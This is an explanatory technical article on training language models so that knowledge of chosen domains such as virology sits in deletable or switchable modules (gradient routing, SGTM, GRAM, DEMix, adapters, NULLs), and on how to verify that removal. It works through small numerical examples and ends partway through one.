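# Separating a Model's Capabilities by Module, and Verifying What Each Module Holds

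## What it means for knowledge to sit in one part of a network

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. By training on billions of tokens, it learns facts and skills from every subject in the training text, including some that could help someone cause harm, such as how viruses spread or how to break into a computer system. Ordinary training does not separate these subjects within the network. Some newer methods try to confine knowledge of a chosen subject to a marked part of the network, so that a developer can later delete that part or switch it off. To check whether the knowledge is confined there, an auditor needs to know how a network is built and exactly what the developer has claimed about the separation.

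### Parameters, blocks and ablation

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them, and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh from those parameters for each new input. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Through the whole stack runs the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token position that every block reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from a noun to a later pronoun. The other main component of a block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function to get an activation a, and adds its own output vector w to the stream in proportion to a:

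new stream = old stream + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Because the layer is a sum, an engineer can choose any of its neurons and heads as the module, the set of parameters meant to hold the target knowledge. Everything else counts as the retained parameters. Ablation means deleting the module or setting its parameters to zero, which removes its terms from the sum. The rest of the network still runs and is called the ablated model. Modules can be small. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and, in each of 16 blocks, reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

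The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is its loss, the average over all T tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | tokens before t)

A lower loss is better, and a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token. Training lowers the loss in small steps. For each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter moved. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Because the gradient has a separate entry for every parameter, an engineer can zero the entries for parameters outside the module, so that a given text changes only the module. Gradient routing, the family of methods discussed here, relies on this. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small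 and narrow dataset, after the main run (pretraining) has ended.

### Absence and exclusivity

To say that a model's virology sits in a module is to make two claims. Absence is the claim that the retained parameters lack the target knowledge. Exclusivity is the claim that the module holds little besides it. Either can hold while the other fails:

| | Exclusivity holds | Exclusivity fails |
|---|---|---|
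| **Absence holds** | Deleting the module takes away virology and little else. | Deleting the module takes away virology, and some general medicine with it. |
| **Absence fails** | The module holds only virology, but the retained parameters hold virology too, so deletion leaves much of it in place. | Both parts hold a mixture, and the module is a label on an ordinary network. |

Incomplete labels can leave a duplicate copy of virology outside the module. The labelled papers train only the module, while unlabelled passages in news articles and forums train the whole network. A module can also end up with knowledge it wasn't meant to hold. If virology papers contain plenty of general medicine and only the module may learn from them, some of that general medicine goes into the module.

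Deleting a module and measuring the model's scores does not establish that the module held all of the model's virology knowledge, or that it held nothing else. If the model gets worse at virology, it was using the module, but its retained parameters may still hold a good part of the subject. Even if its other scores stay the same, the module may have held chemistry that the retained parameters happened to duplicate.

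How much each claim matters depends on what the developer wants the module for. Suppose a developer plans to release a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download. Developers normally guard against harmful requests with refusal training and with classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune away the refusals and run the model without the classifiers. If absence holds, the developer can delete the virology module before release and not depend on either safeguard. Any virology in the remaining parameters would be released with them, and the developer could not recall it.

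A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can instead switch modules on for users it has vetted. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio on such a method, GRAM, in which a single training run produced a model with four modules. Each module can be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, so a vetted biosecurity lab could have virology while the public version lacks it. A developer that left data out of training instead would have to train a separate model for every version. Absence still matters, since an ordinary user might extract leftover virology from the public version. Exclusivity matters more than it does for a release, because a virology module that also holds knowledge of hacking gives the lab knowledge it was not cleared to use. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary and has not applied GRAM to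 any production model.

### Removal, suppression and capability

A claim that a model lacks some knowledge is about its parameters, but most tests look at its outputs. A model can fail every question on a subject because its parameters no longer hold the answers, or because something later in the computation blocks answers that the parameters still hold, a condition called suppression. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) makes this distinction in its goal of robust unlearning, which is to produce a model that lacks the internal mechanisms or knowledge for a task, rather than one that merely performs badly on it.

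Suppression is common in practice. Unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, usually work by fine-tuning it to do badly on chosen data. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models, and checked how existing unlearning methods affected them. The methods hardly changed the vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Suppression may be tolerable for a model behind a company's interface, but it is much worse for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to undo it with further training.

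Stored knowledge also differs from capability, the ability to carry out a task. A capability may draw on facts in the parameters, general reasoning, and text the user supplies. An ablated model that has lost its virology knowledge could still follow a virology textbook pasted into the prompt. Deleting a module can therefore remove all of the targeted knowledge and still leave part of the capability. The GRAM experiments measured how well models predict text, and Anthropic lists the lack of tests on real tasks among the experiments' limitations. Its more basic worry is that some dangerous capabilities may be too intertwined with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

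### The filtered model as a yardstick

No particular loss value marks the absence of knowledge. A model trained without any virology will still predict much of a virology paper, because most of the tokens are ordinary English and general biology helps with many of the others. So researchers compare the ablated model with a filtered model, which they train from scratch without the data labelled as target. Cloud and colleagues call data filtering a gold standard of unlearning because a model cannot have kept what it never trained on. If the ablated model predicts virology no better than the filtered model does, removing the module has done as much as leaving out the data.

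That standard is only as good as the labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set out to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and needed two filtered models. The weak filter dropped articles classed as biology, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The two models hold different amounts of biology, and neither is simply "the model without biology". Labels for web text are rougher still. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it discards over 8% of the training data and still lets some hazardous text through.

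A second difficulty is that networks generalise, so even with perfect labels, a model may learn some of the targeted knowledge from the rest of its data. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it, on only five of the ten digits. The code it learned still allowed accurate reconstruction of the other five. Matching a filtered model therefore shows that the ablated model retains about as much of the targeted knowledge as one trained without the labelled data, but not how much that is.

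### Why researchers draw the boundary during training

Superposition is one reason to doubt the more convenient plan of training a model in the ordinary way, then finding where its knowledge of virology sits and cutting it out. In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is a place name") than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this arises in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to represent five features with two numbers. When all five features occurred often, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own axis and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The features then interfere with one another, since activating one looks like slightly activating its neighbours, but rare features seldom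 occur together, so the benefit of representing all five outweighs the interference. One would therefore expect to see neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Cutting out such a neuron damages several features and may not remove any of them entirely. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how far these toy results carry over to real networks.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed neurons from small language models and then retrained them. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names than to other words, and set the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. The largest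 share of neurons that responded strongly to place names had been in the last layer, but after retraining it was in an earlier one. One surviving neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well.

Because the retraining data taught the task again, the recovery doesn't show how much knowledge the pruning had left. Measuring that would require a comparison model that had never learned place names. The experiment gives clearer evidence about the ranking, which does not seem to have found the neurons the task depended on most, at least in DistilGPT2, another small model. Removing the top-ranked half of its neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

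A better search might help if a correct location told an engineer where to intervene. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing. In a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added random noise to the input for "Paris", which ruins the prediction. They then copied activations from an undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and recorded how much of the probability of "France" returned. They took the layers that restored the answer to be the ones that carry the fact. Separately, they replaced the true answer with a false one at each of nine layers, using ROME, an editing method that rewrites one MLP weight matrix.

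The edits did not work better where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Across every editing task and method Hase and colleagues tried, including erasing facts instead of replacing them, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a model can give a new answer while the old fact stays in its parameters, which is another case of suppression. Their tests covered short factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, and they still think that causal tracing shows where a model carries information, even though it did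 not show where to edit.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about removing knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* and concluded that finding the relevant parameters does not ensure effective removal. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), unlearning in such controlled experiments worked equally well when it changed randomly chosen regions. But the maps may have been bad, since nobody knows the true location of knowledge in an ordinary model. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, removed that uncertainty by writing the personal details of invented people into weights they had picked beforehand. They then ran unlearning methods without revealing the location and scored how well the changes targeted the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.515 on email addresses, although the model's outputs suggested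 it had forgotten them well. A simple method that was given the true location scored 0.915, and fewer addresses resurfaced under attack, but for numerical details such as phone numbers it was no more robust than the best ordinary method.

So an exact location can help, but the methods in use did not find it. Both findings have exceptions. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) identified the storage site accurately in a controlled experiment, but that site did not predict the better place to intervene. Hong and colleagues, however, found that deleting their concept vectors removed the associated knowledge, and Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that a detailed understanding of a model's mechanisms can make unlearning more precise. Locating knowledge after training can work, but it is unreliable, so an auditor would have to verify the location as well as the removal.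 A developer who sets the boundary before training at least knows which parameters to delete.

Training can also change how much removing one kind of knowledge harms the rest. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same Wikipedia text and varied only the share of training steps, from none to all, that used SGTM, a form of gradient routing aimed at biology. The models with more SGTM represented biology more separately from other topics. The researchers left every module in place and applied three standard unlearning methods to each model, none of which used information about how the model was trained. For the same rise in biology loss, the model trained without SGTM lost about four times as much performance on other topics as the most separated models did under two of the methods. Under the third, it lost 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges. Since the data and unlearning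 methods were the same for all six models, the difference came from how they were trained. But SGTM may have altered more than the overlap between topics, so the experiment does not isolate that overlap as the cause.

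## How training can assign knowledge to a chosen module

All the methods described here depend on labels. A developer, usually with a classifier's help, labels some of the training text as belonging to a target domain, such as virology, and some as general text, often leaving a large remainder unlabeled. The training program then treats these groups differently. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network computes its predictions and loss for a batch of text, and a backward pass, in which the program computes the gradient, working back from the loss towards the input. The program can leave a module out of the forward pass, so that the module neither affects the predictions nor learns from the batch. Or it can run the whole network and restrict which parameters it updates. The methods differ in which of these they apply to each group of text, and in how they prepare the network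 to work without the module.

### Gradient routing

The backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus over and over. One can draw a network as a graph in which each node is a computed quantity, with an arrow to every later quantity that depends on it directly. To find how the loss L changes with a node v, the program looks at each node u that v feeds, multiplies the effect of v on u by the effect of u on the loss, and adds up the results. Cloud and colleagues put a weight α on each arrow:

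D(v) = Σ α(v→u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v, with D(L) = 1

D is the routed derivative, and the sum runs over the nodes that v feeds. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient at that arrow, so nothing before it can learn along that path. A fractional α slows learning, and a negative α reverses it, pushing parameters towards worse predictions. The α values can differ for each piece of training data, so they can be set according to its label. They apply only in the backward pass, so a network predicting the text of a virology paper still uses all of its neurons, including those that the paper is not used to train.

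In code, this takes one line per layer:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but treats them as constants in the backward pass. The two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask, so the mask doesn't change the prediction. Only the first term passes a gradient back, scaled by the mask. Storing a separate weight for every arrow and every document would take a lot of memory, so Cloud and colleagues use one mask per group of data and apply it at only a few layers, which adds almost no overhead.

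The masks can go anywhere in the network. In one model, whenever the next token was "California", Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient through every dimension of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18. In the autoencoder for handwritten digits, they split the 32-number code in half and trained one half on the digits 0–4 and the other on 5–9. They also had to penalise large values in the code to stop each half from generalising to the other half's digits. There is no formula for choosing masks. Cloud and colleagues compare the task to choosing a network's architecture, which engineers do by intuition and small trials.

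### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge from a language model in three steps. First, they add randomly initialised neurons to some of its MLP layers; these neurons are the module. Then they train the model from scratch on all the text, but on target tokens they reduce or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers. Finally, they ablate the added neurons and fine-tune very briefly on general text to repair the damage. They chose MLP neurons partly because earlier research had found factual knowledge there, and partly because, in their own trials, removing attention heads did more harm to general performance.

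They tried the recipe on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target stories were those that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the data, and the module was 64 extra neurons in each of the first five of eight layers. The mask depended on the token as well as the story, since the word "the" in a story about a forest has little to do with forests. For "tree", which occurred only in target stories, the original neurons got a weight of −0.75. For "the", which is common in all stories, they learned as usual. "Bird" was about four times as frequent in the target stories as in the others, and its weight was a little over halfway from the "tree" weight to the normal one. The repair step used 64 general stories and usually needed no more than two updates.

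With a negative weight, the original neurons learn to make "tree" less likely while the added neurons learn to make it more likely. Cloud and colleagues speculate that the two sets end up counteracting each other. Deleting the added neurons would then raise the loss on forest stories even if knowledge of forests had never moved into them. Their preliminary measurements suggested otherwise. Compared with a model that had never seen forest stories, the ablated model did worse on the tokens they had not routed and better on the routed tokens, whereas counteracting neurons would have made it do worst on the routed tokens.

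For virology, Cloud and colleagues used a larger model of 0.7 billion parameters and a cruder rule. They picked 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome", "vaccine", "DNA" and "cell", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The original neurons in those layers got a weight of −5 × 10⁻⁸, which is practically zero. After ablation, they trained the model for 32 steps on general web text, without letting the deleted neurons learn again. Because the rule doesn't depend on the surrounding words, it would also route "cell" when the word means a prison cell. They list this as a limitation and expect that some problems will need rules based on whole sequences.

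### SGTM: masking the parameters' own gradients

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the variant that Shilov and colleagues developed, assigns some attention heads as well as some neurons in every block to the module. A module neuron includes its input weights, bias and output vector. A module head includes the matrices it uses to read from the residual stream and its share of the matrix that writes back. Nearly all other parameters count as retained, including the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The exception is the small trainable parameters in the normalisation layers, which are trained on all text and stay after ablation.

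The training program handles the three kinds of text as follows:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled target data | The whole network runs. | The program computes every gradient, then sets those of the retained parameters to zero. | The module |
| Labelled general data | The program sets the module's parameters to zero for this batch. | Ordinary | The retained parameters |
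| Unlabelled data | The whole network runs. | Ordinary | Everything |

SGTM's treatment of labelled general data prepares the network for ablation, because the model learns throughout training to predict general text without its module. Expand, Route, Ablate instead repairs the model after its neurons have been removed. SGTM doesn't need to apply this treatment to every batch. In the Wikipedia experiment, biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues put a random tenth of the remaining articles in the labelled general group and treated the rest as unlabelled, so about 87% of the training text went through the network with no intervention.

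A second experiment used very different proportions. The target was Spanish, and the model was trained on English children's stories and their Spanish translations. About 60% of the tokens were Spanish, and a quarter of the English stories went into the labelled general group. In this experiment the embeddings were trained on both languages, because many Spanish tokens never occur in English and would otherwise have had no trained vectors.

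Cloud and colleagues' code stops gradients at a layer's activations. SGTM lets them flow everywhere and discards the unwanted ones just before updating the parameters. Shilov and colleagues give two reasons for the change, and both are visible in a layer small enough to work out by hand.

### A layer with four neurons

Suppose the residual stream is a single number x, and a layer has four neurons, the fourth of which is the module. Each neuron multiplies x by an input weight u to get its activation a (if the result is negative, a is zero), then adds a times its output weight w to the stream. The starting weights are in the table below. For x = 2, the activations are 2, 1, 3 and 2, and the new stream is

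2 + (2 × 0.5) + (1 × 1) + (3 × −1) + (2 × 0.5) = 2

Suppose the right answer is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient at the output is 2 − 3 = −1. For each neuron, the gradient for w is the output gradient times a, and the gradient for u is the output gradient times w times x. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of SGTM gives the following weights, written as u, w. Every column uses the same starting weights, x and right answer, so only the label differs.

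| Neuron | Start | After a virology batch | After a general batch | After an unlabelled batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | no change | 1.2, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | no change | 0.9, 1.2 | 0.7, 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5, −1 | no change | 1.1, −0.4 | 1.3, −0.7 |
| 4 (module) | 1, 0.5 | 1.1, 0.7 | no change | 1.1, 0.7 |

On the virology batch, all four neurons contribute to the prediction, but only the fourth, which is the module, is updated. On the general batch, the module's weights are temporarily set to zero. The output falls to 1 and the error doubles, so the other three neurons get updates twice as large to make up for the missing one. The module gets no update because each of its gradients contains a factor of a or w, and both are zero.

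Neurons 1 and 4 start with identical weights, which remain identical after the unlabelled batch. SGTM's rules therefore don't steer unlabelled virology into the module. If it does end up there, it must be because the module neuron specialised during earlier labelled batches and now responds more strongly to such text. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

Suppose the program stops gradients at the activations of neurons 1 to 3 on the virology batch, as the earlier code does with a mask of 0. The neurons' input weights stay fixed. But their output weights come after the activations, so their gradients don't pass through the blocked point, and the output weights change to 0.7, 1.1 and −0.7, the same values as on an unlabelled batch. The virology batch therefore changes half of the weights that were meant to stay fixed. This is the first of Shilov and colleagues' reasons.

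The other concerns the layers before this one. They learn from the gradient with respect to x, which depends on every route from x to the output:

1 + (1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1) + (1.5 × −1) + (1 × 0.5) = 1

Multiplying this by the −1 at the output gives a gradient of −1. If the program blocks the activations of the first three neurons, only the direct route and the module's route remain, and the gradient becomes −1.5. Module neurons in earlier layers would then learn from a gradient 50% too large, because it is computed as if the first three neurons did not respond to x, although they do in the forward pass. Such errors accumulate in a real network with many layers. With SGTM, the earlier layers get the correct gradient.

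The example uses the simplest possible update, but Shilov and colleagues trained with AdamW, a common optimiser that also uses a running average of past gradients and shrinks weights slightly at every step. AdamW can therefore change a parameter slightly even when its gradient for the current batch is zero. Using a separate optimiser for each part of the network avoids this, because the program can then skip the update for a whole part.

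Strict masking may also leave the full model weak at biology, even with the module in place, because only a few neurons and heads ever learn from labelled biology text. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried looser versions that use 128 or 256 module neurons per layer instead of 64 and let biology text also train the second matrix of each MLP, or both that matrix and the embeddings. The parameters outside the module that biology text can train stay in the model after ablation.

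### GRAM: one module per domain

SGTM produces one module, and the developer either keeps it or deletes it. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, gives each domain a module of its own. In each MLP layer, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, place a large core MLP next to several small ones, the auxiliary modules, and add up their outputs:

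h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core and the other Es are the modules. Each m is a switch that is either 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. With four domains, N is 5. In a blog post about the method, Roland and colleagues describe the modules as just additional neurons. The usual mixture-of-experts model has a learned router that picks the experts for each token, but GRAM has no router. Data labels determine the switch settings during training, and whoever runs the model sets the switches afterwards. Unlike SGTM, GRAM leaves attention out of the modules. The attention heads belong to the core, as do the embeddings and normalisation layers.

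On a batch of virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it with a probability that Roland and colleagues call auxiliary spread, p_as. If p_as is 0, the core never learns from labelled virology, as in SGTM. Raising p_as makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but leaves more virology knowledge in the core.

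On a batch of general text, the core always runs and learns. The program also switches on one randomly chosen module with a probability called core robustness, p_cr, and that module learns from the batch. This keeps the model's general performance steady whether modules are on or off. If p_cr is too high, the randomly activated modules interfere with both general and domain performance. A third setting, the auxiliary factor p_af, controls how often the program draws batches from each domain. When it draws more domain batches, it draws fewer general ones to keep the total amount of training the same.

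Roland and colleagues used these values in their two main experiments:

| Setting | Children's stories, 26 million parameters | Four specialist domains, 800 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Core neurons per layer | 1,856 | 6,400 |
| Neurons per module per layer | 192 | 640 |
| Chance that a domain batch also trains the core (p_as) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a general batch also trains a random module (p_cr) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
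| Sampling factor for domain data (p_af) | 1 | 4 for code, 3 for the others |

The four domains in the larger experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text.

These settings don't guarantee that the core lacks a module's domain knowledge, or that the module holds only that knowledge. Half of the virology batches trained the core as well as the module, and general text also trained the modules. With a p_cr of 0.2 shared among four modules, each was on for about 5% of the general batches, or roughly 800 million tokens. That is far more than the 40 million tokens in the module's own domain, even if the model saw each of those three or four times. A module may still have picked up little general knowledge, because the core learned from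 the same general text and has ten times as many neurons. But the design alone can't rule out that a module stores mostly general knowledge.

GRAM handles incomplete labels with one more rule, which is that the core and every module run and learn on unlabelled batches. The four-neuron layer can also illustrate GRAM, with neuron 4 as the only module. With a p_as of 0.5, half of the virology batches would change the weights as shown in the virology column, and the other half as shown in the unlabelled column. Most general batches would follow the general column, but each would have probability p_cr of following the unlabelled column instead.

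Each labelled batch switches on at most one module. If training used only labelled batches, a developer who gives a customer both virology and cybersecurity is running the network in a configuration it never trained in. Unlabelled batches do train modules together, but only with all of them switched on.

### Expert layers and adapters

GRAM's use of one module per domain comes from DEMix layers (Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). As Cloud and colleagues describe it, DEMix replaces each MLP with a set of experts, one for each domain, and leaves the attention layers shared. A virology batch passes only through the virology expert, and a general batch only through the general one. In terms of GRAM's equation, exactly one switch is on at a time and there is no core.

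This makes deletion simple, because the general expert has always run without the others and needs no extra training to work without the virology expert. But the virology expert can't rely on a general MLP for grammar and common words, so it has to learn them from virology text alone. Roland and colleagues give this as the reason DEMix does poorly when a domain has little data. The separation also affects mislabelled text. Virology text that the labels miss goes to the general expert, which can't use what the virology expert has learned and so has to learn the subject itself. Under gradient routing, the virology module can run on the same text and may already predict it well, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. Cloud and colleagues describe the general difference as DEMix controlling where computation happens and gradient routing controlling only where learning happens.

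A developer can also separate the two kinds of learning in time. In the version Roland and colleagues tested, the developer trains a base model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each domain. The add-ons are low-rank adapters, or LoRA. For a frozen weight matrix W, an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

(W + BA)h

and only A and B learn. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the thin matrices have an inner dimension of 8, the adapter has 16,000 parameters where W has a million. In this setup the adapter is the module, and deleting it gives back the base model exactly. While training an adapter, Roland and colleagues mixed general text into the domain text, a practice known as rehearsal, so that the model would not get worse at everything else. In their experiments across model sizes, they gave each adapter as many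 parameters as a GRAM module, about 10% of the baseline model's MLP parameters.

The base can't learn from labelled virology, because it is frozen before any of that text appears. The absence of virology from the base therefore depends entirely on the filter. Any virology the filter misses enters the base with the general text, and no adapter can remove it. Exclusivity isn't guaranteed in the same way, because the adapter learns from everything in its batches, including the rehearsal text.

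Shilov and colleagues point out that SGTM resembles an adapter because target text uses the whole network but trains only a small part of it. However, SGTM's retained parameters keep learning between target batches, so the two parts develop together. An adapter must work with a finished model and has limited capacity. Roland and colleagues note that their setting, with little domain data and a single pass through it, favoured adapters, which may lack the capacity for a much larger domain.

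### NULLs: a set of neurons for every document

One module per domain works for a handful of domains, but not for a developer who may have to remove any one of millions of documents, for example after a copyright claim. Natively unlearnable language models, or NULLs, are meant for that case. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly six million articles as a separate source. Each MLP layer has a backbone of 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 further neurons, called sinks. Each article switches on only 100 of the sinks. Its title seeds a pseudo-random number generator that picks the 100, so the same article always gets the same sinks without a stored list. When a stretch of training text contained several articles, the researchers blocked attention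 between them so that information from one article's sinks could not reach another article's text.

Only the combination of sinks is specific to an article, because articles share individual sinks. Each sink is active for one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles, and two articles share an average of 1.25 sinks per layer.

NULLs also don't restrict gradients. Every article trains both the backbone and its own sinks, and the separation is supposed to arise by itself. When a fact appears in only one article, both parts begin to learn it, but updates from all the other articles keep disturbing it in the backbone. The article's sinks are off most of the time, so they get much less interference and learn the fact sooner. Once the sinks predict the fact, the loss no longer pushes the backbone to learn it, and any trace there fades. Facts that occur in many articles are constantly reinforced and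 end up in the backbone. Ghosal and colleagues took this mechanism from their earlier *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which gave each training sequence a set of neurons to isolate memorised text.

The two groups disagree about whether target text should train the shared parameters. Ghosal and colleagues argue that gradient routing and SGTM isolate sources so completely that the model can't learn jointly from them. That is a fair description of strict masking, where labelled target text doesn't train the retained parameters, but it fits the methods as a whole less well. Unlabelled text trains all the parameters in SGTM, and GRAM's p_as lets a developer choose how much the core learns from each domain. Roland and colleagues see the restriction on gradients as a potentially important advantage of GRAM because it is meant to keep target knowledge out of the core.

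If every article is its own source, facts about viruses that recur across thousands of articles will be stored in the backbone, where no mask can remove them. To make virology removable, a developer would have to treat all virology text as a single source with one set of sinks, much as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. The developer would then again need good labels to identify the virology text.

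There are two ways to remove a source. The first is to stop using the source's mask. In their experiments, Ghosal and colleagues applied the mask of the most similar remaining article instead. This leaves the weights unchanged, which is fine on a company's own servers, but if the weights were public, anyone with the mask generator could work out the missing mask from the article's title. The second is to set the article's sinks to zero permanently. Because articles share sinks, every other article then loses an average of 1.25 of its 100 sinks in each layer, and the losses add up with each removal.

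## How target knowledge reaches the rest of the network

Target knowledge can get past the module in two ways. Labelled text may train some retained parameters directly, because most methods leave a few of them open to it. Text that the labels missed can train all of them, and how much they learn from it depends on what the module already does with such text. The methods differ in how far they leave each way open:

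| Method | What labelled target text can train outside the module | What unlabelled target text can train outside the module |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM, biology on Wikipedia | Normalisation parameters | Everything, with the module running |
| SGTM, Spanish stories | Normalisation parameters and embeddings | Everything, with the module running |
| Expand, Route, Ablate | Output weights in the masked layers, all the unmasked layers, attention and embeddings | Everything, with the module running |
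| GRAM, 800 million parameters | The whole core, on half of the batches | The whole core, with every module running |
| DEMix | Attention and other shared layers | The shared layers and the general expert, with the target expert off |
| Adapter on a frozen base | Nothing | The whole base, before the adapter exists |

### What labelled text can still train

In SGTM's Wikipedia experiment, training on a labelled biology article could change almost nothing outside the module. In the bilingual experiment it could change more, because Shilov and colleagues let Spanish stories train the embeddings, which the model also used at its output to score possible next tokens. Training on Spanish would tend to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar places, and removing the module leaves those vectors intact. The ablated model could be unable to put a Spanish sentence together and still retain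 rough information about which Spanish words are used in similar ways.

In one variant of the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues kept the module at its usual size but let training on biology articles also update the output matrices of the MLP and attention layers. The model ended up better at general text, but the trade-off was worse because, for a given loss on general topics, it retained more biology knowledge than the strictly masked model or either filtered model.

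Shilov and colleagues compared strict masking with the loosest of the versions described earlier, which had a larger module and let biology text train the embeddings. For each model, they estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same biology loss, as a share of the full training run. With the module in place, the strictly masked model matched an ordinary model given 15% of the compute, and the looser one reached 70%. After ablation, the strict version fell to 1% and the looser one to 12%, compared with about 5% for the filtered models. A developer who wants to sell access to the full model might accept the looser version's 12%, but one about to publish the weights probably shouldn't.

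Expand, Route, Ablate leaves more paths for target knowledge to reach the rest of the network. As the four-neuron layer showed, blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation still lets labelled text change that neuron's output weight. Cloud and colleagues also masked only five of eight layers in the children's-story model and eight of twenty in the virology model, so the remaining layers learned from forest stories or virology tokens without masking. When Shilov and colleagues tried this kind of masking on Wikipedia, the trade-off between biology and general text was about the same as for the weakly filtered model. The masked model also trained far less efficiently, ending at roughly the level the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through its run.

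GRAM's core has the most direct exposure to target knowledge, since it trained on half of the labelled domain batches in the 800-million-parameter experiment. If the model trained on each of its 40 million virology tokens about three times because of oversampling, the core trained on about 60 million virology tokens, more than the baseline model did in its single pass through the data. Yet Roland and colleagues found that with full labels, switching off a module made the model perform about as poorly in that module's domain as a filtered model.

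The core learned little despite so much direct training, probably because the virology module was running on every one of those batches and the core had to learn only what the module had not already predicted. If that's right, GRAM relies on absorption even for correctly labeled text.

When an adapter is trained on a frozen base, the base learns nothing from the labelled text. An auditor can know this without a theory of how the two parts interact. The only remaining concern is text that the filter missed, which the base may have learned from.

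### How the module changes what other parameters learn

On unlabelled text, the module runs with the rest of the network and adds its output to the residual stream. This changes the activations that later layers receive and the error used to update every parameter. The four-neuron layer is enough to show both effects.

Suppose that labelled virology batches have already raised the output weight of neuron 4, the module, from 0.5 to 0.9, and that every other weight has its starting value. An unlabelled virology batch arrives with x = 2 and a right answer of 3. The new stream is

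2 + (2 × 0.5) + (1 × 1) + (3 × −1) + (2 × 0.9) = 2.8

Before the module specialised, the output was 2 and the gradient at the output was −1. Now the gradient is −0.2, so every retained weight moves a fifth as far as it would have. For example, neuron 1's output weight goes from 0.5 to 0.54 instead of 0.7.

The module also gets a larger share of the learning. A neuron's output weight is a factor in the gradient for its input weight, so the module's input weight now moves by 0.036 and neuron 1's by only 0.02. When the two neurons were identical, both moved by 0.1.

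The signal to earlier layers is more worrying. It depends on every route from x to the output:

1 + (1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1) + (1.5 × −1) + (1 × 0.9) = 1.4

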